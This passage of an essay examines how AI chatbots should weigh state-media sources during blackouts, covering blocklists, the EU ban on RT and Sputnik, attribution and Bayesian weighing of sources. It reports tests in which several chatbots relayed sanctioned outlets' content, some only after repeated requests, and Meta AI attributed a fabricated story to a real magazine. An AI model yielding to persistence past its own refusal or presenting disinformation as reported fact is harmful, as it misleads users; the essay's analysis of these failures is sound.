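Designations also reflect politics. FDD presents its findings as a problem of propaganda serving "U.S. adversaries", but Turkey is in NATO and Qatar hosts a large American air base. In 2020 the US Justice Department called Al Jazeera an agent of Qatar's government and ordered its American social media division to register as one. Nieman Lab notes that this followed years of lobbying paid for by the United Arab Emirates, which has long quarreled with the network. The lobbying may help explain why the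 department scrutinized Al Jazeera so closely, but it doesn't make the department wrong about who funds the network.

The US Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America (VOA) and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Critics doubted its independence long before 2025, partly because its outlets had to carry government editorials, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025). But the agency had systems that protected its journalists from interference, and State Media Monitor rated it independent from 2022 to 2024. In 2025, after the Trump administration took direct control, State Media Monitor reclassified it as "state-controlled".

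In the web text that Li and colleagues examined, all of the English pages from American state media would have counted as independent under the earlier label. Under the 2025 label, 58.3% of them, or about nine million pages, count as controlled. Nearly all of those pages date from before the takeover, so a blocklist based on the 2025 label would exclude a VOA report from 2015 because of what happened to VOA ten years later.

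The new label may also cover too much. State Media Monitor's June 2026 profile of the agency justified the rating partly on the grounds that the government had frozen money for Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, which are separate non-profit corporations. By October, State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) had narrowed the rating to the federal broadcasters and noted that the corporations "require individual assessments". The October version also relies more on evidence of editorial interference, including a report by the American broadcaster NPR that an executive overseeing VOA's Persian service had urged staff not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. NPR published the report in January 2026, the month of Iran's protests.

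A blocklist that consistently excludes state media would now have to exclude VOA. If its maintainers exempt American outlets, the rule is really about adversaries. If they apply the rule to VOA's whole parent agency, the system loses Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service, which has resumed work and which Beijing can't edit. A better list would grade each outlet separately, date each grade and limit it by subject, so that VOA's Persian service in 2026 got a warning on American policy and its archive from 2015 did not. But the main attraction of a list is that the system doesn't have to work out what an article is about and who has a stake in it, and every refinement gives some of that work back to the system and makes the list harder to maintain.

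### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

European Union law bans some of the outlets on the blocklist. The EU banned RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and later banned other Russian outlets. The rule forbids companies to broadcast the outlets' content or help others broadcast it, including over the internet.

Enforcement has been patchy. ISD's *Holding the line* tested 58 domains belonging to sanctioned entities through the three largest internet providers in each of six member states, and the providers blocked fewer than a quarter of the attempts. RT also uses mirror sites, which carry the same content under other names. One that it registered on 6 March 2022 was still available across the EU in April 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). RT's and Sputnik's own sites no longer appeared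 in Google search in the EU, so a chatbot could give European users content from those outlets that they would not find through Google.

In June and August 2026, RSF asked six chatbots for news from the banned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full press reviews with headlines, links and quotations, and didn't always mention the sanctions, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, citing the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes complied after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. The testers asked for RT by name, so they knew the source. The test is therefore evidence of whether chatbots comply with the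 ban, but it provides little evidence of how often they use RT when answering other questions.

Whether the ban applies to chatbots is unsettled. It arguably does, because the rule covers distribution by any means, and a chatbot that quotes and links to RT helps RT reach an audience. Google has already had to restrict search results. In May 2024 the European Commission also clarified that hosting content for sanctioned media entities is illegal, according to Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024). But the Commission's reasoning was that hosting makes "economic resources available" to those entities, and a chatbot that writes its own summary isn't hosting RT's pages. It is also doubtful that a paraphrase counts as broadcasting. In October 2025 Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to settle the matter. Almost a year later RSF asked it to investigate whether OpenAI was breaching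 its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation, and to begin infringement proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look at them more closely.

A chatbot that enforces the ban is following a local authority, much as a Chinese chatbot does when its developer drops sources that the regulator calls questionable. The cases differ in important ways, because the EU publishes its list and leaves the rest of the press alone, and RT's French branch could challenge the ban in court, though it lost in 2022. Still, governments that support one side in a war are deciding whether their citizens may access the other side's broadcasters. The list also reflects foreign policy more than editorial control. The EU hasn't banned China Daily, for example, though the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department owns it. The ban is therefore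 a poor guide to which sources an AI system should believe, even where the system must obey it.

### What exclusion loses

Governments usually make damaging admissions through state media, so a system that excludes those outlets could miss unusually strong evidence. Reuters or AFP would probably report a major admission within minutes, but they might not pick up a provincial governor's remark about a morgue. When they do relay an official figure, the blocked outlet's claim enters the answer under an approved outlet's name, and a check of the outlet alone won't detect it.

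Excluding state media can also remove the only reporters on the scene. Israel has kept outside media from entering Gaza independently, but Al Jazeera has had correspondents there throughout the war. The network says Israel has killed at least ten of its journalists in Gaza since 2023. A rule against state-controlled media would drop Al Jazeera's reports and keep those of newsrooms that could not get in. Israel, a party to the war, has banned Al Jazeera since May 2024, so a developer who applied the rule would be doing what Israel wants, whatever the developer's motive.

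Excluding state media would mostly reduce coverage from poorer and less free regions. Almost four in five of the 392 outlets that State Media Monitor rated state-controlled in 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa (116), Asia (86), Eurasia (54) or the Middle East and North Africa (52). Small languages would also lose text. According to Li and colleagues, controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur web text in the collection they examined, and almost 6% of the Khmer. Much of that is surely propaganda, but some of it is the only written record of facts that nobody had much reason to falsify, such as a new road or a local official's name.

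Reputable foreign outlets also make mistakes, but a rule to trust them gives a system no reason to doubt a particular report. If none of these outlets could reach Mashhad, the system may have no sources for an answer. It should then tell the user that no approved outlet has published a death count, not that there are no reports of deaths.

### Labels and lower rankings

Defenders of lists can answer much of this criticism by having systems label state outlets or rank them below independent ones instead of excluding them. Maristany de las Casas takes this view in an interview quoted in ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025), arguing that it's "not only an issue of removal" and that users need to understand the sources they are reading. Labeling or ranking keeps the admissions and local reporting in state media available, and wrongly labeling an outlet does less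 harm than wrongly excluding it.

Lowering a state outlet's rank works only when the search returns another source to put above it, so the method does little in a data void, where users need it most. For example, a search engine might give a Tasnim page a relevance score of 0.9 and an exile site's page 0.6. If the system halves the score of every state-controlled outlet, Tasnim drops to 0.45 and the exile site comes first. During a blackout, there may be no exile page at all. Tasnim is then the top result even at 0.45, and the model receives the same document it would have received without the penalty.

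Labels don't have that weakness, as long as users see them. In the Demos test, 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without disclosing that a sanctioned source was involved. Developers would do better to have software attach labels from a register than to rely on the model to disclose such sources. But a label tied to a web address misses mirror sites and reposts, such as the RT article that ChatGPT cited from an Azerbaijani site.

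A label also describes the outlet rather than the claim the user wants to know about. If Tasnim reported forty deaths in Mashhad and later admitted to four hundred, both reports would be labeled "state-controlled", though the second would be much better evidence.

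## Reporting every side with attribution

A system that reports every side with attribution says who made each claim instead of rating each outlet. If a user asks how many people died in Mashhad, it gives the government's figure, an exile group's figure, and any other count it finds, naming the source of each. It neither excludes Tasnim nor vouches for it, and it leaves the user to decide which figure to believe.

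### Why leave the judgment to the reader

"Officials put the dead at forty" is true as long as officials gave that figure, even if four hundred people died. A system that attributes its claims can therefore be accurate even when nobody has good evidence about an event, but if it picks a number itself, it may be confidently wrong. This matters most in the first days of a shutdown, when often nobody outside the government knows the death toll and the system has to say so to be honest.

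Readers can also check an attributed answer. If it links to the ministry's statement, they can check whether the ministry counted only civilians, or whether it has since revised the number. If a system blends several counts into one estimate, readers have much less to look up. Some readers also have information that the system lacks. Someone who grew up in Mashhad may know that the hospital an exile group cites closed years ago.

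Giving verdicts also raises the question of who should decide. A company whose chatbot ruled on every disputed killing would be judging dozens of conflicts in countries where it has no staff, and each mistake could reach millions of people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says in a commentary on neutrality that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

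Companies also have a less principled reason to present every side. Fortune (2025) reported that AI developers faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration and a political climate in which complaints of bias could become serious business risks. Anthropic had just scored leading models on political even-handedness, giving its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Even-handedness is sensible when a model discusses tax policy, but a model that learns to give both sides on taxes might also do so with a death toll, which has a right answer.

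### What news agencies do

News agencies used attribution long before chatbots existed, partly because they sell the same report to newspapers with opposing politics. A reporter who didn't see an event names the person who described it and explains how that person would know. If the source could go to prison for talking, the reporter withholds the name but keeps the description, such as "a doctor at the hospital". Reporters usually write "said", because "admitted" implies that the statement is true and "claimed" suggests that it isn't.

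When an agency can't check a figure, it normally tells readers that it "could not independently verify" it. The phrase describes the agency's own work, and the figure may still be true, though people often read it as a sign of doubt. A careful report also explains what prevented verification, such as a phone outage or soldiers who escorted the reporter and chose what to show. A reader who knows that AFP's reporters couldn't reach the bombed school in southern Iran will treat an official's description of the damage differently. The agency may play down official pressure in these explanations to protect its bureau.

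A chatbot that attributes every claim copies only part of what news agencies do. Agency reporters attribute what they haven't confirmed, then try to confirm it. Once they have seen the bodies or matched a video to a street, they can state the fact on their own authority, so attribution marks only what the agency hasn't yet established. Editors also reject claims that are too weak to print. A chatbot has no reporters to send, so "could not independently verify" is misleading if it only ran a search. "I found no report by anyone who reached the city" would be more accurate.

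### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI says its model should generally give context without taking a stance on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. On factual questions, the model should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

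The number of people who died in Mashhad is a factual question, so these rules favour a conclusion where the evidence supports one. But people also hold competing views on it, and the rule for such topics mixes how widely a view is accepted with how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance is a reasonable guide to evidence where people can argue freely. A government that controls the press can make its account the most widely published, and perhaps the most widely believed, without offering any evidence. Someone quoted in the discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post about the original 2024 version, had a similar worry, that "popular opinion determines attention and truth".

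OpenAI illustrates its approach with a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989 and adds that China heavily censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and an answer that describes the square as a historic landmark without mentioning the killings. It argues that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This case is fairly easy because decades of testimony and footage have established that a massacre took place. The death toll is harder to establish, and the part of the answer that OpenAI published gives no number.

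A separate honesty rule may matter more here. By default, the model should not mislead a user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If a system knows that a ministry commands the police who fired on a crowd, but reports the ministry's death toll without saying so, its answer could break the rule even if every sentence is true. Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models can override both the honesty and objectivity rules with explicit instructions, though OpenAI doesn't want third parties to introduce biases into ChatGPT itself that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

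OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the rules, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This affects questions like "why did the protesters burn down the hospital?" when nobody has shown that they did. In October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could be a reason to leave the verdict to the reader, but giving readers two numbers without an explanation does little to help them understand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI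 Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules and more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to offer balanced information and use neutral terms on genuinely contested questions, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also asks that Claude's confidence follow the evidence even when this means disagreeing with a government body, which is hard to reconcile with treating an official death toll as the default answer.

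So both companies want balance mainly on questions of value and conclusions on questions of fact. The Mashhad case is a question of fact, but it is difficult because good evidence is scarce and one party to the dispute is responsible for much of that scarcity.

### False balance

Critics of attribution object that equal space suggests equal support. Journalists have argued about this for years when covering climate change. *Balance and fairness*, a guide to journalism ethics, asks whether a reporter who quotes an official denying global warming must add that scientists agree it is happening. Leaving that out lets the denial stand unanswered, but presenting the consensus as just another opinion may lead readers to conclude that experts are divided.

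A government can exploit the practice of reporting every side, because it can create a dispute by denying a fact. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets then blamed Ukraine. "Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the attack" would have been accurate, but it would have given Moscow the dispute it wanted. When researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all of them rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

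Numbers are even easier to exploit. Suppose 400 people died and a rights group counted them correctly. A reader who splits the difference between the group's figure and the ministry's will estimate 220 deaths if the ministry announces 40, and 200 if it announces none. The bigger lie lowers the estimate further, and the ministry loses nothing by telling it as long as the system prints both figures without comment. Not all readers split the difference, but many will assume that the truth lies somewhere in between.

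The "conflicting reports" answers that Alyukov and colleagues found have the same problem. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argued that institutions often present both sides to avoid looking biased, and that this is "not good enough for high stakes situations". The commenter wanted models to separate empirical claims from value judgments. That would help with Mashhad, where people who disagree about whether the protests were justified can still try to establish how many people died.

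Defenders of attribution can reply that it doesn't require equal space. A good reporter gives a baseless denial one line and a well-documented count several paragraphs. I think most people who favour attribution mean something like this, and it's a much better policy than a bare list of claims.

But deciding that the denial is baseless means weighing the evidence, which this approach was supposed to leave to the reader. The system also has to decide who counts as a side, since five outlets that copied one exile group's figure are still only one side.

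The objection is weaker in the first hours after an attack, when "each side blames the other" may be all that outsiders can establish. A system that named a culprit then would often be guessing. The harm comes from repeating that sentence after satellite images or shell fragments have shown who carried out the attack.

### Two answers about Mashhad

Attribution can include more than a name. Here are two answers to the question of how many people died in Mashhad, with invented figures and details. This one only lists the claims:

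> The interior ministry says 40 people died. An exile rights group says 400. Neither figure has independent confirmation.

This one adds what each claimant could see and what it stands to gain:

> The interior ministry says 40 people died. It commands the police who fired on the crowd, and it has access to hospital records but hasn't published them. An exile rights group says 400 died, based on calls to relatives and to staff at two hospitals before the phones went dead. The group campaigns against the government and has nobody in the city. I found no report by an outside journalist who got into the city.

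Both answers leave open which number is right. But the short one attaches the same warning to both figures, even though they are unconfirmed for different reasons. The ministry could release its records at any time, while the rights group can't reach the people it would need to call. A reader of the longer answer can see this difference and why the group might overcount.

The longer answer is harder to write well. The system has to know who commands the police and how the group collected its names, and if it guesses, it adds new errors. It can also slant the answer through its choice of details, for example by calling the group "opposition-linked" and the ministry just "the ministry", which warns the reader about only one of them. The reader still doesn't know how much weight to give each figure, because that would require an estimate of how likely each party was to give its number if the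 number were false.

Chatbots sometimes add this kind of detail already. NPR reported that when researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered in a single sentence that the reported numbers seemed to "originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts" and not from audited data.

### A doubt in the sixth paragraph

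It also matters whether a system questions a claim's attribution or only the claim itself. In a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point and described what had "been reported". Le Point had published no such report. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media.

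Meta AI expressed some doubt, but only after several paragraphs that treated the story as the work of a well-known magazine. In its sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", it wrote that it couldn't find confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments of more than 20,000 illegal stays, and it repeated the caution at the end.

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than none. A caveat gives readers who reach it a reason to look further, which a flat assertion wouldn't. But Wack doubted that a caveat excuses an answer in which "you have to scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach it.

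The caveat also missed the main problem, which was that Le Point had never run the story. It concerned missing government confirmation, and ending the sentence with "yet" suggested that confirmation might still arrive. Meta AI had followed the form of attribution by naming a source and noting what it couldn't confirm, but it had attributed the claim to the wrong party. Moving the caveat to the top would have helped a little. Checking Le Point's site for the article would have helped much more, because Meta AI could then have opened its answer by telling the user that the report appeared to be fake.

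## Weighing each claim by its source's interests, access and independence

To weigh a claim, a system estimates how likely the source would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. If the interior ministry says 40 people died in Mashhad, the system estimates what the ministry would have announced after 40 deaths, after 400 and after none.

### Judging claims instead of outlets

The best argument for this approach is that one outlet can be informative on one subject and worthless on another. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You would normally believe him, but you would stop if you opened your eyes and saw that he was wearing a blindfold, even if you didn't doubt his general honesty.

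Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A list of approved outlets works like a set of credentials. It can't easily account for interests, because an outlet's interests change with the subject.

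A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgments this way. The doubt is most serious for technical disputes, where a layperson can't follow the evidence. A dispute over a death toll is closer to Goldman's other example, a juror comparing two eyewitnesses, because outsiders can find out whether a witness was there and could see what happened.

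Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use two numbers to describe a partly reliable source. The true positive rate, p, is the probability that the source reports something if it is true. The false positive rate, q, is the probability that the source reports it if it is false. A source that never reports a falsehood has a q of zero. A source that ignores the facts, like a coin flip, has equal p and q. A partly reliable source has p greater than q and q greater than zero.

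In a footnote, Bovens and Hartmann distinguish the reliability of a particular report from the reliability of the source as a whole. If a source never raises a false alarm, you can fully believe its alarms, even if it misses most fires. Even a consistent liar is useful to someone who knows that everything the liar reports is false.

Bovens and Hartmann's model treats an unreliable source's reports as random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to this and models such a source as systematically biased, which better describes a newsroom that takes orders from a ministry.

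### Bayes' rule, with one state outlet

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change a belief. Its odds form is:

Pr(H | E) / Pr(not-H | E) = [Pr(H) / Pr(not-H)] × [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H)]

H is the claim, such as "people died", and not-H is its denial. E is the evidence that a source published a certain report. Pr(H) is the probability of the claim before the report, and Pr(H | E) is its probability afterwards. Pr(E | H) is the probability that the source would publish the report if the claim were true, and Pr(E | not-H) is the probability that it would if the claim were false.

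The fraction on the left is the posterior odds. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the report should move belief. A ratio of 1 means the report should leave belief unchanged. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose a state outlet always comments after a demonstration and either denies or admits that people died. The probabilities here are invented:

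| The outlet's statement | Probability if nobody died | Probability if people died | Result from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody died | 0.99 | 0.90 | "No deaths" rises to about 52% |
| People died | 0.01 | 0.10 | "Deaths" rises to about 91% |

The denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in favour of "no deaths". It is very weak evidence because the outlet would probably have issued it even if people had died. The admission has a ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10, in favour of "deaths". Starting from even odds, the outlet would issue a denial 94.5% of the time, so most of what it publishes on the subject is nearly useless, but a blocklist would also remove the small part that is very useful.

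The prior odds also matter. If witnesses had already seen police fire into the crowd, the system might start with odds of 9 to 1 that people died. The denial would then lower the probability of deaths only from 90% to 89%.

The same newsroom may deserve much more trust on a different subject. Suppose no official minds the truth about a bus crash coming out, so the newsroom denies that anyone died with probability 0.99 if there were no deaths and 0.05 if there were some. Its denial now raises the probability of no deaths from 50% to 95%.

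### What the source gains by saying it

Interests can distort a report even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. The company-sponsored researchers may have believed their conclusions. People seem to allow for this kind of distortion to some extent. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well language models guard against persuasion, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding.

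The economics of biased reporting helps predict when an interest will distort a story. An outlet gains something from a false story, such as an official's favour or a donor's attention, but loses something if anyone exposes it. The outlet has a reason to publish if the gain exceeds the loss multiplied by the chance of exposure. A news agency loses a great deal when exposed, but a state outlet loses much less if its readers have nowhere else to go. A blackout makes exposure less likely for everyone, including exile groups, so a system should trust an interested source less during a blackout than before it.

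In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks whether a layperson's situation is hopeless if all the experts may be biased. In a controlled information environment, nearly every source has a stake in the answer, but the stakes often conflict, which helps. If a ministry and the exile group that wants to bring it down both say that at least 40 people died, no shared motive explains the agreement.

Statements against interest carry weight for a similar reason. In the example, the outlet rarely admits to deaths, but it is ten times as likely to admit to deaths that happened as to deaths that didn't, which produces the 91%. A rare admission would not be evidence if the outlet were just as likely to make it when it was false.

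But a government may also announce deaths to show that the crowd was armed or to frighten people into staying at home, and one security agency may want to embarrass another. If such motives increase the probability of a false announcement from 0.01 to 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the same announcement raises a 50% probability only to 67%.

Dividing a statement into parts helps an AI system weigh it. When a government says "Rioters killed twelve people," it admits that twelve people died and blames rioters for the deaths. The admission may go against the government's interest, but the blame serves it, so the system can accept the deaths and still doubt that rioters caused them. Similarly, a ministry that announces 40 deaths admits that people died, perhaps to make a count of 400 look absurd. Its announcement is good evidence that at least 40 people died, but very weak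 evidence that no more did.

A source may also admit something true to earn trust that it can exploit later. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services use human sources, describes an adversary who supplies a stream of true but unimportant reports and then adds one damaging falsehood. A system that trusted the source for its record of accuracy would believe the falsehood too.

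### What the source could have known

An honest source that couldn't have learned the truth is no more useful than a well-informed source that always says the same thing. Either source's report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An exiled editor who lost contact with Mashhad before the shooting can be sincere and still provide no evidence about how many people died.

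Access also weakens as a report passes from person to person. *From Unreliable Sources* treats reliability as the share of information that survives each step, and multiplies the shares. If a nurse's account reaches her cousin with a reliability of 0.5, and the cousin passes it on to a newsroom with a reliability of 0.9, the newsroom receives it with a reliability of 0.45. A system should therefore check how many people passed the report along and what the first of them could see. A nurse can count the bodies that reached her ward but not those that soldiers took elsewhere.

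### When two reports count as one

Suppose each of two sources reports deaths with probability 0.8 if people died and 0.2 if nobody did. One report multiplies the odds that people died by 4. If the sources worked independently, two reports multiply the odds by 16, which raises even odds to a 94% probability. If the second report is certainly a copy of the first, the pair multiplies the odds by only 4, which gives 80%.

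The system usually can't be sure whether the second source copied the first. Suppose the probability that it did is one half. If people died, the probability of seeing both reports is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72, where the first term covers copying and the second covers independent reporting. If nobody died, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Seeing both reports multiplies the odds that people died by 0.72/0.12, or 6, which brings the probability to 86%.

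The answer is lower than 10, the midpoint between 4 and 16, because a shared mistake suggests copying, which accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12.

Goldman derives the general rule. Write X for the first source's assertion of H and Y for the second source's. The likelihood ratio for the pair is:

[Pr(X | H) × Pr(Y | X, H)] / [Pr(X | not-H) × Pr(Y | X, not-H)]

If the second source repeats everything the first one says, as a disciple repeats a guru, both terms for Y equal 1 and cancel out, so the second report adds no evidence. The same is true if the follower repeats only 40% of the guru's claims, as long as the follower is no more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. The second report adds evidence only if the second source was more likely to repeat the claim if it was true than if it was false. That can happen because the second source had separate sources of its own, or because it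 checked the first story and would have dropped it if it were weak. For example, an agency that phones the families on an exile group's list adds evidence, but a newspaper that only reprints the list doesn't.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copy could be informative if a careful editor reprints only from people who have often been right, because the choice to reprint is then a sort of recommendation. This matters little where a ministry tells editors what to reprint.

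Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their text-matching software missed all the test articles that a language model had reworded.

They also asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report of each, and phi4 accepted 21%. When given three identical reprints under different outlets' names, they accepted 71% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reprints came from one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three reprints, but none when the note was added. All four models are now old, and Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, so current chatbots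 may do better. Still, developers could use software to group the copies before the model reads them. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, showing the model one report from each group cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points.

Sources that want the same thing can also agree without copying each other. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how Maronite Christian informants, who wanted help in a civil war, assured Israel's Mossad before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon that the population would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. Iraqi opposition figures likewise told Western intelligence services that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so each extra informant added very little evidence. Five exile groups that all want foreign governments to act raise the same problem, even if they never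 speak to each other.

Other agreement is hard to explain unless the claim is true. The essay imagines two people who each guess a seven-digit code and warn that their guess is worthless. If they haven't communicated, the chance that they give the same number by coincidence is one in ten million. Bovens and Hartmann discuss a related effect in *Testimony* (2003), where an odd story from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a more likely one. Two unreliable groups that separately record the same name, street and hour of death therefore provide better evidence than two that both say "hundreds".

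Detail alone doesn't make a single source's account more reliable. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball gave German intelligence elaborate descriptions of mobile weapons laboratories, and American and German services believed him partly because he was so specific. But nobody independently confirmed his account, and each added detail made it less likely that the whole story was true.

### What silence shows

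The same rule applies when nobody publishes anything. Suppose a user asks about a rumour that dozens of people died in a city with working phones and a free press. The probability that no report would appear by the next day might be 0.05 if they had died and almost 1 if they hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so the lack of reports would raise a 50% probability that the rumour is false to about 95%.

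In a city under a blackout, the probability of silence after dozens of deaths might be 0.90. The ratio is then about 1.1, so the lack of reports raises the probability that the deaths didn't happen from 50% to only 53%. A system that treats silence the same way with or without a blackout will be most reassuring about the places where governments hide the most. Silence can also become stronger evidence over time. If the phones have worked for a month and families still haven't named any dead, the rumour is much less likely to be true than it was on the first day.

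A source's silence can also be evidence. Imagine a state agency that denies 99% of false rumours about killings and 90% of true ones, and ignores the rest. If it ignores a rumour, the odds that the rumour is true rise tenfold, just as they would if the agency admitted the rumours it now ignores. To draw this inference, an AI system would need to know the agency's habits, and the silence could have another cause, such as a power cut in the newsroom.

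An internet shutdown is some evidence that the government has something to hide. But governments also cut the internet to stop crowds from gathering, so a shutdown is better evidence of unrest than of deaths.

With the invented figures from earlier, an answer about Mashhad could now go further than attribution:

> At least 40 people probably died. The interior ministry gave that figure, and I know of no reason for it to invent deaths that people would blame on its own police. The ministry would gain by understating the toll, so the real number may well be higher. An exile rights group counts 400, but it opposes the government and lost contact with the two hospitals it relied on, so I can't confirm a number that high. The newspapers that repeat the group's count add no evidence of their own.

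A reader who thinks the ministry did have a reason to invent deaths can see which sentence to reject.

### The A-to-F and 1-to-6 scale

Intelligence services have separated sources from their claims since the 1940s. Under the Admiralty Code, which NATO also uses, an officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
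| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An officer can mark a report E1 if it comes from an unreliable source but others have confirmed it, or A5 if a trusted source reports something improbable.

In practice, officers seldom treat the two grades as independent. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. The army manual told them to grade source and information independently, but only ten treated the grades that way. The rest expected reliable sources to give accurate information. Samet also describes an earlier field exercise in which 74% of graded reports got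 the same mark, B2.

The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. When Samet asked for the probability that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true, their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. They gave more weight to the number than to the letter. On average, they gave an E1 report a 0.75 probability of being true and an A5 report a 0.38 probability.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people from outside the profession. The analysts rated E1 reports slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 reports, but rated A5 reports more trustworthy. The two groups made similar judgments overall, so training in the code doesn't seem to change people's judgments much. Neither this study nor Samet's could test whether the code leads people to the truth, because the participants graded hypothetical reports that were neither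 true nor false.

*From Unreliable Sources* criticises the code for recording a source's reliability and a claim's plausibility without any rule for combining them. Bayes' rule supplies one. The code also gives each source only one letter, so it can't distinguish the state outlet's denials, which have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, from its admissions, which have a ratio of 10. An E would be right for the denials but far too low for the admissions.

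### "The probabilities are guesses"

Nobody has measured how often a given ministry admits to killings, so the figures of 0.99 and 0.90 are guesses. Critics can fairly object that using them in a calculation makes them look like measurements.

One reply is to use ranges. Suppose the outlet denies real deaths with a probability between 0.80 and 0.97, and reports deaths that didn't happen with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02. If the system starts at even odds, a denial raises the probability of no deaths to between 50% and 55%, and an admission raises the probability of deaths to between 60% and 98%. The system can therefore be confident that the denial is very weak evidence. It can be more cautious about the admission, whose strength depends heavily on how often the outlet invents deaths, and should look for evidence of that rate next.

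*From Unreliable Sources* points out that exact numbers matter little when rival explanations are far enough apart, as when two strangers name the same seven-digit code. This is less often true of death tolls, where 200 and 400 may both fit the evidence. In that case, the system should give only the range. Any other method also involves guessing. A developer who blocks an outlet, for example, has in effect guessed that nothing it publishes is worth reading.

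### Starting beliefs and local witnesses

A more worrying objection is that the authorities may have written some of the text a model was trained on. If state media supplied most of its training text about a province, the model may start out rating killings there as very unlikely and the people who report them as untrustworthy.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) analyses what happens when someone revises belief in a claim and trust in its source at the same time. In Bovens and Hartmann's version, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random, by default with even odds. Suppose a system starts with a 5% belief that police killed anyone in a town and a 50% trust in a local witness. When the witness reports killings, the system's belief rises to about 14%, but its trust in her falls to 9%. Even if her report was true, the system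 will give less weight to whatever she reports next.

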